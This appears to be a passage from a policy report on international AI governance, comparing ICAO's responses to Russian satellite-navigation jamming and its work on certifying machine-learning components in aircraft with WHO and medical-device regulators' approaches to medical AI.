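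In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden gave the ICAO Council evidence of interference with satellite navigation. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces their figures, in which the share of flights affected in their airspace rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, or 41,282 flights that month. The six states used measurements to trace the signals to Kaliningrad, Pskov, Saint Petersburg and Smolensk. ITU's Radio Regulations Board had already concluded in March that the source was inside Russia, so ICAO did not have to rely only on the complaining governments. The six states also argued that a state's right under ITU's constitution to deny satellite navigation for defence purposes applies only within its own territory.

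The Council urged Russia to stop, and on 7 July its president asked Russia to report within thirty days on what it had done in response. Russia did not reply. Article 54(j) of the Convention requires the Council to report infractions to member states, and Article 54(k) requires it to report them to the Assembly if a state does not act within a reasonable time after being notified. The Convention does not define an infraction, and in 1999 the Council agreed to consider using Article 54(k) only when important considerations were at issue. On 2 September it decided that this case qualified.

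ICAO announced that its Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea in separate resolutions on 3 October. The Council had already made several decisions about North Korean interference around Incheon, South Korea. The interference had been going on since October 2024, according to an ICAO text that ALA reprinted.

ICAO therefore moved from the Council's discussion of the six states' evidence to a formal condemnation in less than four months, which is quick for an organization of 193 states. But it could not force anyone to stop jamming. The Assembly can suspend a state's vote for not paying its dues or for defaulting in a formal dispute, but a report under Article 54(k) does not trigger suspension. The threat of closed airspace was also much weaker, because the EU had already shut out Russian airlines after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia did fail to regain a seat on the Council at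 the same Assembly, but a European diplomat quoted in The Star attributed this partly to American pressure over the war in Ukraine, so it is weak evidence that jamming itself had diplomatic consequences. ICAO's *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly* (2023) reproduces an earlier resolution on Russian infractions of the Convention, which the Assembly adopted in 2022.

The Assembly also supported measures that did not need Russian cooperation. According to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, the Assembly asked manufacturers to speed up work on equipment that can withstand interference, and encouraged states to maintain a minimum navigation network that does not depend on satellites. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same kind of resilience for AI. Building resilience may be the most useful thing an agency can do when it cannot stop the source of a danger.

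The interference continued, and on 3 November 2026 it affected almost all of NATO's eastern border, according to RNTF's *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank in one day* (2026). Two months earlier Ukraine had notified ICAO that Russian airspace was unsafe, which Russia's aviation agency disputed. As Großwald's *Ukraine Notifies ICAO That Russian Airspace Is Unsafe* (2026) explains, ICAO cannot close airspace, so Ukraine had to ask member states to ban flights over Russia.

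A formal dispute under Article 84 is slower. Australia and the Netherlands brought one against Russia in 2022 over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The Council's decision is dated 30 June 2025, but ICAO suspended it that September pending an appeal to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86, an appeal automatically suspends any Council decision except one on whether an airline is complying with the Convention.

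### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Most of these arrangements work for AI that a manufacturer builds into an aircraft, because the software goes wherever the aircraft goes and needs the same approvals. ICAO's members have begun to use them for AI, and in November 2026 they asked ICAO for guidance on AI in aviation. The arrangements are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that people reach over the internet.

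A country can inspect a foreign aircraft when it lands, but it has no similar opportunity to inspect an AI model on servers abroad. It can instead forbid hospitals to use the model, block the service, or fine a developer that has offices or customers in the country. These measures are useful against a commercial service, but much less useful against a model that people have already downloaded.

The Chicago Convention makes clear which state is responsible for an aircraft. Articles 17 and 18 give each aircraft the nationality of the one state that registers it, and Article 31 makes that state responsible for its certificate of airworthiness. An AI model is harder to assign to one state. A company might train it in one country and run it on servers in a second for customers in fifty others. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can make a copy that no government has registered. Governments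 could negotiate a rule that makes the developer's home state responsible, but it would be hard to apply to modified copies.

Mutual recognition also requires an agreed minimum standard. Regulators can test whether an engine keeps running after it sucks in a bird, and they broadly agree on what counts as a pass. General-purpose AI models have no comparable worldwide minimum. Until governments agree on one, they would have little reason to accept a certificate from another country's AI regulator in place of their own checks.

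Article 41's grace period would also be too long for AI. The article exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submits its prototype for certification less than three years after the standard's adoption. This is reasonable for aircraft, which airlines fly for decades, but developers replace their leading AI models within months, so the same period would exempt several generations of them. A standard for AI would have to govern how developers test and change their models, since rules about any particular model would soon be out of date.

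The greatest difference between aviation and AI may be the balance of power. The EU can ban a small foreign airline with little harm to itself because passengers can take another one. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to pressure, and a government that shut out their best models would deprive its own hospitals and companies of them. Even the largest airline needs permission to fly abroad, but neither country needs anyone's permission to train a model at home. The jamming case also suggests that governments will put up with condemnation if they come to see frontier models mainly as a source of military strength.

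ICAO's audits would be easier to copy for AI than its pressure on airlines. An international organization could examine whether each country has an AI regulator with enough legal power and qualified staff, without inspecting AI models. But AI has no equivalent of the landing rights that a country's airlines can lose, so other governments would first have to make something else of value, such as access to advanced chips or to their markets, depend on passing the audit.

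## AI and pilotless flight in civil aviation

In 2025 ICAO's members debated how far to apply their rule-making process to AI, and mostly decided to study the subject further. The Assembly, which includes all member states, held its 42nd session in Montreal from 23 September to 3 October, and several governments proposed that ICAO take the lead on AI in aviation. Meanwhile, regulators in Europe and the United States were working with industry on the more technical problem of how to certify an aircraft component whose behavior comes from training data rather than a programmer's instructions.

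### What the 2025 Assembly decided

Singapore and Thailand's *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), co-sponsored by Canada, China and South Korea, proposed a plan in stages. ICAO would start a forum with other UN bodies, standards organizations, companies and academics, and survey how the industry already uses AI. Its expert panels would examine how AI affects their own fields, such as flight operations. The secretariat would then write a nonbinding circular or manual for states. Singapore and Thailand feared that without such guidance countries would adopt conflicting practices, creating safety and liability problems for international flights. They did not ask for a binding standard, but wanted the survey to help ICAO decide whether one was needed.

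Saudi Arabia's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into ICAO's Work Programs* was mainly about ICAO's own use of AI. The secretariat could use it to find risks in global safety data, simulate changes to airspace and extract information from the documents that states submit. Saudi Arabia wanted the Council to adopt principles for trustworthy AI, but these would have governed ICAO's work, not that of airlines or manufacturers. It also proposed adding the words "Artificial Intelligence" throughout the Assembly's resolution on innovation.

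The Assembly's Executive Committee considered these papers along with others from Latin America and the United Arab Emirates. According to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025), a common theme was that ICAO should develop comprehensive regulatory frameworks for AI. Some states, which the committee did not name, replied that this would be premature and that ICAO should start with a strategic vision and a high-level framework. The committee leaned towards caution and warned against being "overly prescriptive at this early stage".

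ICAO could reasonably wait, because a SARP that fits one kind of AI badly could stay in force for many years. But manufacturers are designing products now, and if ICAO waits until the technology settles, the larger national regulators will have written their own rules and have less reason to change them.

The committee also agreed not to name any specific technology in the new resolution, so that the Assembly would not have to amend it as technology changed. The resolution therefore asks states to assess innovations "in a technology agnostic manner" and does not mention AI. This will probably keep the text current for longer, but it gives the ICAO Council no explicit instruction about AI. The committee left the Council to decide the best course of action, taking into account ICAO's innovation policy and the need for funding from outside the regular budget. ICAO's work on AI may therefore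 depend partly on which governments volunteer to pay for it.

One clause of the resolution calls on states to encourage companies from outside the aviation industry to take part in ICAO's work if they have developed innovations that aviation might use. That description fits the developers of general-purpose models, but the clause does not require any company to take part.

The committee also noted that the secretariat was planning a strategic foresight exercise with states, the UN, industry and academics on AI in aviation. The secretariat would invite participants by letter once it had worked out the project. In response to a separate proposal from Brazil, the committee agreed that ICAO's guidance should refer, where appropriate, to regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try out a new technology under controlled conditions.

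### The task force on AI

The committee's report on innovation, where the main discussion of AI took place, does not mention an AI task force, but press coverage suggested that the Assembly had gone further. *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety* (Goytia, 2025) reported that ICAO would create such a task force to develop certification systems and evaluation methods for AI-enabled technologies.

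The task force exists, but it is older and narrower than that article suggests. The United Arab Emirates' *Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Aviation Security (AVSEC)* (2025) explains that ICAO's Aviation Security Panel decided in April 2025 to establish it, five months before the Assembly met. Aviation security means protection against deliberate attacks, as distinct from the safety of the aircraft itself. In ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025), the committee "welcomed the recent establishment" of the task force under the agenda item on security. ICAO announced that the Assembly had endorsed a task force to develop strategies "for aviation security", and Passenger Terminal Today's *ICAO adopts aviation security and safety updates* reported this correctly.

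Much of the discussion that led to the group concerned airport screening. China described software that finds prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage, and South Korea asked for international guidance on certifying such equipment. The committee agreed that states needed guidance on how to evaluate it but recognized certification as each state's responsibility. The task force was due to report to the panel's next meeting, which ECAC's *European Coordination Group discusses positions ahead of key ICAO security meetings* (2026) dates to 13–17 April 2026. Its assignment does not cover AI in flight controls or landing systems.

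### ICAO's work on AI in 2026

In January 2026 ICAO began a global survey on how states and industry govern AI in aviation, similar to the study Singapore and Thailand had proposed. ICAO received replies from 81 states and administrations, fewer than half the number of its members, even after it extended the deadline by a month. Of these, 29 had a governance framework and three used AI extensively. The true proportions may be lower, because countries without an AI policy have less reason to respond. In Asia and the Pacific, three of the 19 that replied had a framework, and only China's was comprehensive.

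Respondents used AI most for data analysis and decisions, followed by airport operations. Much of the AI now used in aviation is therefore probably outside the aircraft, where certification does not apply. Respondents mainly wanted ICAO's help with guiding principles and with safety assurance and certification, and they listed the lack of international standards among their main difficulties.

ICAO passed the results to a working group on innovation under its Air Navigation Commission. The secretariat's regional office described two possible next steps: advising ICAO to keep studying the issue, or proposing a task force to start on "high-level deliverables". The task force, the more ambitious option, would only begin to decide what to write.

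According to its *Annual Report 2025*, ICAO has also included approaches for AI in its Global Air Navigation Plan. The plan guides how states modernize air traffic services. Updating it only every six years suits radar stations and control centers better than it suits AI, but the Assembly's technical commission agreed to that interval because states needed more time to carry out the plan, according to ICAO's *Technical Commission Report* (2025).

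The next large meeting is a symposium in Dubai on 1–3 February 2027. ATC News' *Save the Date* (2026) lists the symposium's subjects, which include data quality, the reliability of AI models, states' ability to oversee them, and accountability "as AI-supported functions extend beyond traditional aviation regulatory boundaries". ICAO is evidently aware of the problem, but a symposium cannot extend those boundaries.

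### Why a learned component is hard to certify

When a manufacturer wants approval for conventional flight software, its engineers normally follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They start by asking what would happen if the software failed. The worse the consequences, the more evidence they need. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and write code to meet each one. They then check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

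The engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

A neural network can be put through the formal steps of this method, but doing so defeats the method's purpose. The program that runs the network is short and easy for engineers to trace, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, often millions of them, which a training algorithm has adjusted until the outputs match a set of examples. No engineer can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. Test coverage does not help either, since a few images may exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will treat the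 next image.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft for the EU, explained the difficulty in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). Engineers may be unable to fully describe a machine-learning system's behavior by passing requirements down from one level of design to the next, because they cannot separate that behavior from the data and learning process that produced it. The system's performance may also change in conditions that differ from those in its data.

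Testing alone cannot realistically show that a learned component is safe enough for a critical function on a large airliner. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so engineers need about 3/λ hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below λ. For a rate of one in a billion, that is three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Aviation has dealt with this in conventional software by relying on a disciplined development process instead of a measured failure rate, but a learned component weakens the evidence from that process.

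### An example: finding the runway

Suppose a company wants to certify a landing aid for small aircraft. A camera in the nose photographs the view ahead, and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then calculates whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, studied a similar system in 2020. The figures below are illustrative.

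The company has to define the system's operating conditions before it can say how well the system works. It might limit the network to daylight, visibility of at least five kilometers, paved runways with painted markings, and the last three kilometers of an approach. Each limit has to be measurable. A limit such as "good weather" would be useless because neither the test team nor the aircraft could tell when it had been met.

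The training images have to cover this whole range. If the company divides five conditions, such as the height of the sun and the distance to the runway, into four bands each, it gets 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Twenty approaches for each combination would total more than 20,000. Thousands of images from one approach would not provide the same coverage, because they are nearly identical. The company would probably simulate the rarer combinations, and would then have to show that a network trained on artificial images also works on real ones.

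**Testing.** The test images must come from airports that the network did not see in training. Otherwise it might score well by recognizing a familiar hangar beside the runway. If the company flies 3,000 representative test approaches and the network makes no dangerous error, the company can be 95% confident, by the formula above, that the error rate is below one in a thousand approaches. The company should also try to make the network fail by blurring the images, simulating raindrops on the lens and including taxiways and straight roads that look like runways. It has to repeat the tests on the computer that will be used in the aircraft, since engineers often simplify a network's numbers to fit it onto smaller hardware.

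One dangerous error in a thousand landings is far too many, so the company adds a separate program, called a run-time monitor, to catch the network's mistakes. It is conventional software, and engineers can trace every line of it. The monitor checks that the aircraft is within the permitted conditions, that the marked corners form a plausible runway, and that their position matches satellite navigation and a map. If a check fails, the monitor removes the guidance and alerts the pilot.

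If the monitor misses one in a hundred of the network's errors, the combined rate falls to one in 100,000. This assumes the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. A parallel runway has the right shape and nearly the right position, so it might cause both to fail. Jamming like that now common near Russia's borders would also prevent the comparison with satellite navigation. If the company makes the monitor too sensitive, pilots will get so many false alarms that they stop trusting the system.

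After approval, the company must freeze the network's weights so that it does not keep learning in flight. The test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the weights changed with every landing, the regulator would soon have no evidence about the network actually flying, and two aircraft of the same type might behave differently. The company can still collect difficult images in service, train a new version on the ground and submit it for approval with new test results. It must also keep monitoring the frozen version, because airports repaint their markings and cameras age.

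The method relies on narrow operating conditions, careful data and a second system that limits the damage, rather than on an explanation of how the network recognizes a runway. It works because the company, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, has only one task to define.

### The rules that fill in the detail

EASA published the second version of its AI roadmap in May 2023. The roadmap is a plan and has no legal force, but it introduced a scale that regulators can use to sort applications by the role that people keep:

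- At Level 0, AI gathers or analyzes information without any link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it assists a person, as when the runway detector draws a box on the pilot's display.
- At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, for instance by steering the autopilot while the pilot supervises.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The same network can fall under different levels depending on how the manufacturer uses it. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. The pilot needs training, suitable alerts and enough time to take over.

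The practical advice is in EASA's concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, refined the Level 1 guidance and added guidance for Level 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 to support later rulemaking. A research project on approving machine learning supplied methods for the hardest parts of the runway example, such as showing that the data are complete and that a model will work on images that were not in its training data.

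EASA's proposed rules go further. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it still described as a proposal in September 2026. The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in every sector. For certified aircraft, the Act requires the EU to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but does not apply most of them directly. EASA does the technical work. Legislators have set common aims for all sectors and let the aviation regulator decide what evidence shows that an aircraft meets them. This division of labor between general AI law and sectoral oversight works in the EU because EU institutions can bind both sides, a power that no international body has.

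In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favors starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing safety rules. It also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. The roadmap creates no new requirements for manufacturers, so the FAA still has to judge applications under its existing rules.

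Two industry standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been preparing a joint standard since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software, beginning with models that developers train in advance and then freeze. The committees were still working on the draft in 2025, later than first planned. If the FAA and EASA both accept the finished standard, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for the two largest Western regulators.

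ICAO wrote none of these documents. Its airworthiness standards are broad, and it has long left detailed certification methods to national regulators and industry committees. This is efficient because the engineers who understand neural networks in aircraft mostly work in those bodies. But it complicates mutual recognition. Without an ICAO minimum standard specifically for AI, a country with weak methods can approve an AI component and still meet the general standards on paper, and other countries would in principle have to recognize the certificate.

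EASA offers regulators in other regions a list of questions and does not ask them to copy its model. The questions include what a system must not be used for, how its developer chose the data, and what access the authority needs to check the answers. A small authority could put these questions to a manufacturer long before it could write its own rules. Judging the replies is harder because few small authorities employ the machine learning specialists this requires.

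### Aircraft with no pilot on board

Pilotless flight and AI raise different questions, although people often discuss them together. A remotely piloted aircraft may contain no AI, because a person on the ground flies it over a radio link, while an ordinary airliner with two pilots may contain several neural networks. ICAO calls an aircraft "autonomous" if it does not allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight.

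Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention forbids pilotless aircraft to fly over another country without its special authorization, and requires states to control them so that they do not endanger other aircraft. ICAO's more recent standards focus on remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders and share airspace with airliners. Standards for remote pilots' licences became applicable in November 2022. ICAO set 26 November 2026 as the start date for a larger set of standards on operations, airworthiness and the radio link between pilot and aircraft.

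This package keeps the basic structure of aviation law. The aircraft needs a certificate, the operator needs approval and a licensed person is in command, though from a building. It does not cover an aircraft that nobody can control. That distinction is less clear in practice, because a remotely piloted aircraft has to fly itself, usually along a programmed route, whenever the radio link fails.

Other parts of the Convention are harder to adapt. Article 29 requires an aircraft to carry its crew's licences on board, and Article 32 has the country of registration issue or recognize those licences. Lawyers can read these articles broadly enough to cover a remote pilot, though a flight might then involve one country that registered the aircraft, another where the pilot sits and a third that it flies over. A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot to license, so governments would have to decide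 whether its operator, manufacturer or somebody else takes on the pilot's legal duties.

ICAO's Legal Committee met in Montreal from 26 to 30 October 2026 (ECAC, *Legal Task Force looks ahead to key 2026 aviation legal meetings*, 2026). It confirmed that ICAO must continue working on how the Chicago Convention and other treaties apply to aircraft flown without a pilot on board, according to the ICAO announcement in ATC News (*ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*, 2026). This work is meant to prevent countries from adopting conflicting rules. The committee's conclusions, which now go to the ICAO Council, leave open whether governments need to amend the treaties. Earlier amendments to the Convention suggest that this could take a decade.

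Rules for the high seas are needed sooner, because only ICAO's rules of the air apply there. According to ICAO, its Assembly agreed in October 2025 to speed up measures, including interim solutions, for remotely piloted and other unmanned aircraft over the high seas.

Compensation is also unresolved. *Pathways for AI integration in ATM*, by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organizations, reports that Kazakhstan asked the Assembly for common liability rules because existing conventions do not adequately cover autonomous or AI-directed flights. If an autonomous aircraft crashed into a house abroad, the homeowner might face an operator, a manufacturer and a software supplier who each blamed the others.

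CANSO also describes an industry paper which argues that today's flight rules are out of date. Visual flight rules, for example, assume a person who can look out of the window and avoid other aircraft. The paper proposes that authorities set performance requirements and let automated systems take over some responsibilities. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want a firmer limit, and insist in *Artificial intelligence in civil aviation* that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that people must keep full control. Pilots have jobs to protect, but the available evidence also gives them a reason for caution. Modern airliners achieved their safety record with trained people on board, who sometimes handle situations that the designers of the automation did not foresee, so that record is little evidence of how safe the same aircraft would be without them.

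### AI tools around the aircraft

Regulators have strong control over AI inside certified aircraft. A manufacturer cannot install a neural network that affects safety without a regulator's approval, and the regulator can ask for the training data, restrict the conditions of use and require the weights to stay fixed. It also knows which company to hold responsible. The technical standards are unfinished, but regulators can refuse approval if they are not satisfied, so a delay in finishing the standards mostly costs the manufacturer money and does not make passengers less safe.

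Control is much weaker over the AI that airlines, airports and maintenance firms use in their daily work. Singapore and Thailand mention crew scheduling, gate allocation and checks for errors in flight plans. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) covers AI in safety work, which relies on growing volumes of operational data. Most of these uses do not change the aircraft, so the manufacturer has nothing to certify.

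If a maintenance planner asks a general-purpose AI model to turn a manufacturer's 60-page bulletin into a checklist and the model leaves out one inspection, a mechanic may miss a crack even though the aircraft still has all its certificates. Under EASA's sensible test for such tools, a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output for safety, the airline or maintenance firm should have to show that the tool is good enough for the risk involved.

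The test is hard to apply in practice. A planner who compares the whole checklist with all 60 pages saves little time, so there will be pressure to check only a few items. If nobody verifies the output in full, the tool needs formal qualification, which requires information about its data and any changes to it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no aviation approval to lose and can decline to provide that information. The regulator can then forbid the airline to use the model for that task, but only if it knows about the use. EASA's first suggestion to other authorities is to find out where they and the organizations they oversee are already using AI.

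Regulators' use of AI could also weaken oversight. The United Arab Emirates told the Assembly that ICAO should set baseline criteria for validating the AI that aviation authorities use, and the Executive Committee agreed that ICAO needed to study the subject. An inspector who relies on an AI summary of an airline's safety records may miss the same problem as the airline, particularly if both use the same model.

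Aviation regulators have no influence over a model that an attacker uses. In May 2026 Europe's airport association warned its members about "Mythos"-class AI, systems with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models. According to InTravelReport's *ACI Europe calls for collective action against emerging AI cyber threats* (2026), such systems can find, combine and exploit software weaknesses by themselves at unprecedented speed. The United Arab Emirates reported that ICAO's cybersecurity panel had discussed in June 2025 whether AI creates new kinds of attack or only makes existing ones easier, and had decided to study the matter further. The difference may not matter much to an airport, which has to repair its software faster in either case. Neither ICAO nor the airport's national aviation authority can ask the developer to withhold the model.

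## WHO and medical AI

Sectoral oversight is harder in medicine than in aviation because a patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom without involving a doctor, a hospital or a regulator, while an airline passenger cannot choose the software that helps fly the aircraft. WHO has published guidance for developers of large AI models as well as for governments and hospitals, but it is not binding. National regulators decide which medical products companies may sell.

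### Binding powers that WHO has not used for AI

No binding WHO instrument deals specifically with medical AI. Regulations under Article 21 of WHO's constitution bind every member that does not opt out, but members have adopted them on only two subjects, the international spread of disease and the naming of diseases and causes of death. Members also adopted a convention on tobacco in 2003 and one on pandemics in 2025, both under Article 19.

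The World Health Assembly could probably adopt a regulation covering some medical AI. Article 21(c) covers "standards with respect to diagnostic procedures for international use", and software that looks for tuberculosis in a chest X-ray arguably performs a diagnostic procedure. A regulation could therefore specify how accurate such software must be and how its maker must test it. The same regulation would be hard to extend to software that recommends a treatment or writes a discharge letter. Articles 21(d) and (e), on product safety and on advertising and labelling, apply to "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products", and a government that disliked the rules could argue that software is not similar enough to qualify.

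A convention could cover all medical AI, but it would bind only the states that accepted it. Those states would also have to report to the Director-General every year, under Article 20 of WHO's constitution.

### The guidance

WHO has relied on guidance instead. In June 2021 it published six ethical principles for AI in health, after eighteen months of deliberation among experts, according to WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*. WHO wants AI to protect people's autonomy, promote their well-being and safety, be transparent and explainable, have someone accountable for it, include everyone, and be responsive and sustainable. These principles are so broad that they rule out very little, but the 2021 document also gave more demanding advice, such as that regulators should require evidence from randomized trials on new patients and not just a comparison with existing datasets.

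In October 2023 WHO published regulatory considerations, prepared in consultation with regulators around the world. They cover documentation, risk management throughout a product's life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation among the parties. This guidance is much closer to the daily work of a device regulator, and is probably most useful to countries that have not yet written their own rules.

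WHO then issued guidance on general-purpose models, which it calls "large multi-modal models" because they can handle images and other data as well as text. It presented the guidance at a press briefing on 18 January 2024, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. WHO reissued the guidance in 2025, and BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) lists it under that date. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) divides responsibility among developers, "providers" who adapt a model or build it into a product, and deployers.

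WHO asks developers to disclose what data they trained a model on, keep the data up to date, and assess privacy risks before processing it. It also says developers should pay a living wage to the workers who screen the data for abusive material. They should involve doctors and patients from the start, imagine in advance how the model might fail, and have testers try to make it misbehave. A developer that does not want its model used for health can block health questions or attach a clear warning to the answers.

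WHO also wants developers to design these models for "well-defined tasks". That is sensible advice for a device that reads X-rays, but it is hard to see how the developer of a general-purpose model could follow it.

WHO makes more recommendations to governments than to any other group. It says they should assign an agency to assess and approve models and applications intended for health care, and that regulators may need to see the source code, training data and weights. Governments should require models to be predictable, interpretable and open to correction, and should audit the early stages of development. After a large-scale release, independent auditors should publish results broken down by age, race, disability and similar characteristics. Hospitals should not experiment with unapproved models for clinical decisions outside an authorized trial. Harmed patients should be able to claim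 compensation even if it is hard to establish which company was at fault. WHO concedes that drug regulation already overwhelms regulators in many poorer countries, so few of them could do all this soon.

WHO says deployers, such as hospitals and health ministries, should not use a model where known biases or errors make it unsuitable. They should tell users about the risks, and not in fine print. They may have to withdraw a model even if no law requires it. WHO also expects them to keep prices affordable and to ask developers for models in more languages.

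The requests about the model itself concern its training data, design, early audits and weights. A hospital cannot carry out any of them, and a government can do so only if it has some power over the developer. WHO argues that only developers can make certain decisions, and that leaving all responsibility to the companies and hospitals downstream would open a "massive hole" in oversight. It also reports that several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for something close to this, by asking officials in the European Union and elsewhere to regulate risky applications instead of the underlying models.

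WHO nevertheless took no position on whether regulators should assess every general-purpose model, regardless of use, or only the largest. Its experts worried that assessing all of them could entrench the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply. This concern is reasonable, but without a position from WHO, health ministries lack its advice on whether anyone should examine a frontier model before release. WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology developed. The 2024 text still treats these models' ability to do a wide range of tasks as unproven, though they now plainly have it.

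Much of WHO's AI work in 2026 has aimed to help countries and researchers assess the technology. In September WHO (2026) released a report on the ethics review of AI-related health research, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators and funders. According to WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026), it was due to meet its partners in that initiative, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization, in Hangzhou, China, the same month. WHO and the OECD also developed a step-by-step tool for judging new health technologies and choosing how to govern them. The tool was due to go online on 10 November, according to WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026). Such help may improve national decisions, but it gives WHO no new authority over developers.

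Many governments need help governing medical AI. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region use AI for diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern it, according to *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the governance gap, because a country with no AI strategy may still regulate diagnostic software as a medical device.

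### Device regulators and their forum

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. When WHO wrote its 2024 guidance, the FDA had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most for only one or two narrow tasks. In the EU, the maker of any device above the lowest risk class generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to check products. The EU's AI Act adds its own requirements and classes an AI device as high-risk if it needs this outside assessment.

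These authorities align their methods through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group that includes regulators from the United States, the EU, China and Japan. WHO takes part as an observer. The forum has no treaty and cannot bind its members, but its members can keep a product off their markets, which WHO cannot do.

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles, including that manufacturers should understand a product's intended use, keep test data separate from training data, test the device in realistic clinical conditions, and monitor it after release. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the list as practically identical to one that the United States, Britain and Canada published in October 2021. The forum therefore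 took more than three years to adopt principles that three of its members had already written. A draft follow-up, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links the principles to each stage of a device's life and lists common evaluation metrics and the information that labels should contain.

A small group of experienced regulators is well placed to write technical rules, but most poorer countries do not belong to it. WHO insists in its guidance that high-income countries and large technology companies must not be the only ones to shape the international rules for AI. The division of labor in medicine is fairly close to what WHO warned against, although China and Brazil are members of the forum.

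### One question about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had chest pressure for forty minutes, and the pain is spreading to his left arm. He may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. He types the same description of his symptoms into two products.

The first is an app sold to sort adults with chest pain into emergency, same-day appointment and routine care. Because the maker declares this purpose, the app is a medical device in both the United States and the EU. Before selling it, the maker must provide evidence that it works for these patients, including how often it misses an emergency. Afterwards the maker must report serious failures, control changes to the software and advertise only what regulators have accepted. EU rules for diagnostic software become stricter as the possible harm from a wrong answer increases, and this app could miss a fatal heart attack.

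The second product is a general chatbot, which its developer offers for writing, programming and answering questions. WHO quotes one regulator's view that general-purpose models are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices" if their developers make no medical claims. On that view, the developer needs no approval from a health regulator and does not have to measure how often the chatbot misses a heart attack. Data protection law in many countries still limits what the developer can do with the man's health information, and consumer protection law forbids it to mislead him. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess systemic risks. None of these laws requires clinical evidence that the answer about chest pain is right.

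The two answers could even come from the same model, if the app's maker had built its product on it.

The rules differ because of intended use, the purpose for which a manufacturer offers a product. US and EU law both define a medical device by its purpose rather than by everything it can do, so a kitchen knife is not a medical device just because it can cut skin. A declared purpose also identifies the patients and the decision involved, so a regulator can test the product and consider what error rate is acceptable. If a chatbot's developer declares no medical purpose, the regulator would have to choose what to test from thousands of possible questions.

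However, the developer largely controls the declaration. Its chatbot can answer millions of health questions while telling users that the answers are not medical advice. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators do not have to accept such wording, since they can also consider how a company advertises and presents its product. WHO notes that disclaimers do not exempt a product from device law, and thinks that chatbots that give medical advice are likely to count as devices under current US and European standards. A general chatbot that answers the man's question fits this description, but it also fits the other regulator's description of a model that needs no approval.

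WHO proposes that governments identify applications in the grey zone between medicine and "wellness", set common standards for them and prohibit those that fall short. Regulation would then depend more on how a product is used than on how it is labelled. Regulators would also have to decide how much health advice a general product can give before it counts as medical, and a low threshold could cover search engines and textbooks.

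### Approving an update in advance

Manufacturers will want to improve an AI device as they collect more data, but the regulator has examined only the version in the original application. In the aviation example, the company had to submit each retrained network for approval. Medical regulators have a more flexible method, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorizes them, the manufacturer can make them later without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

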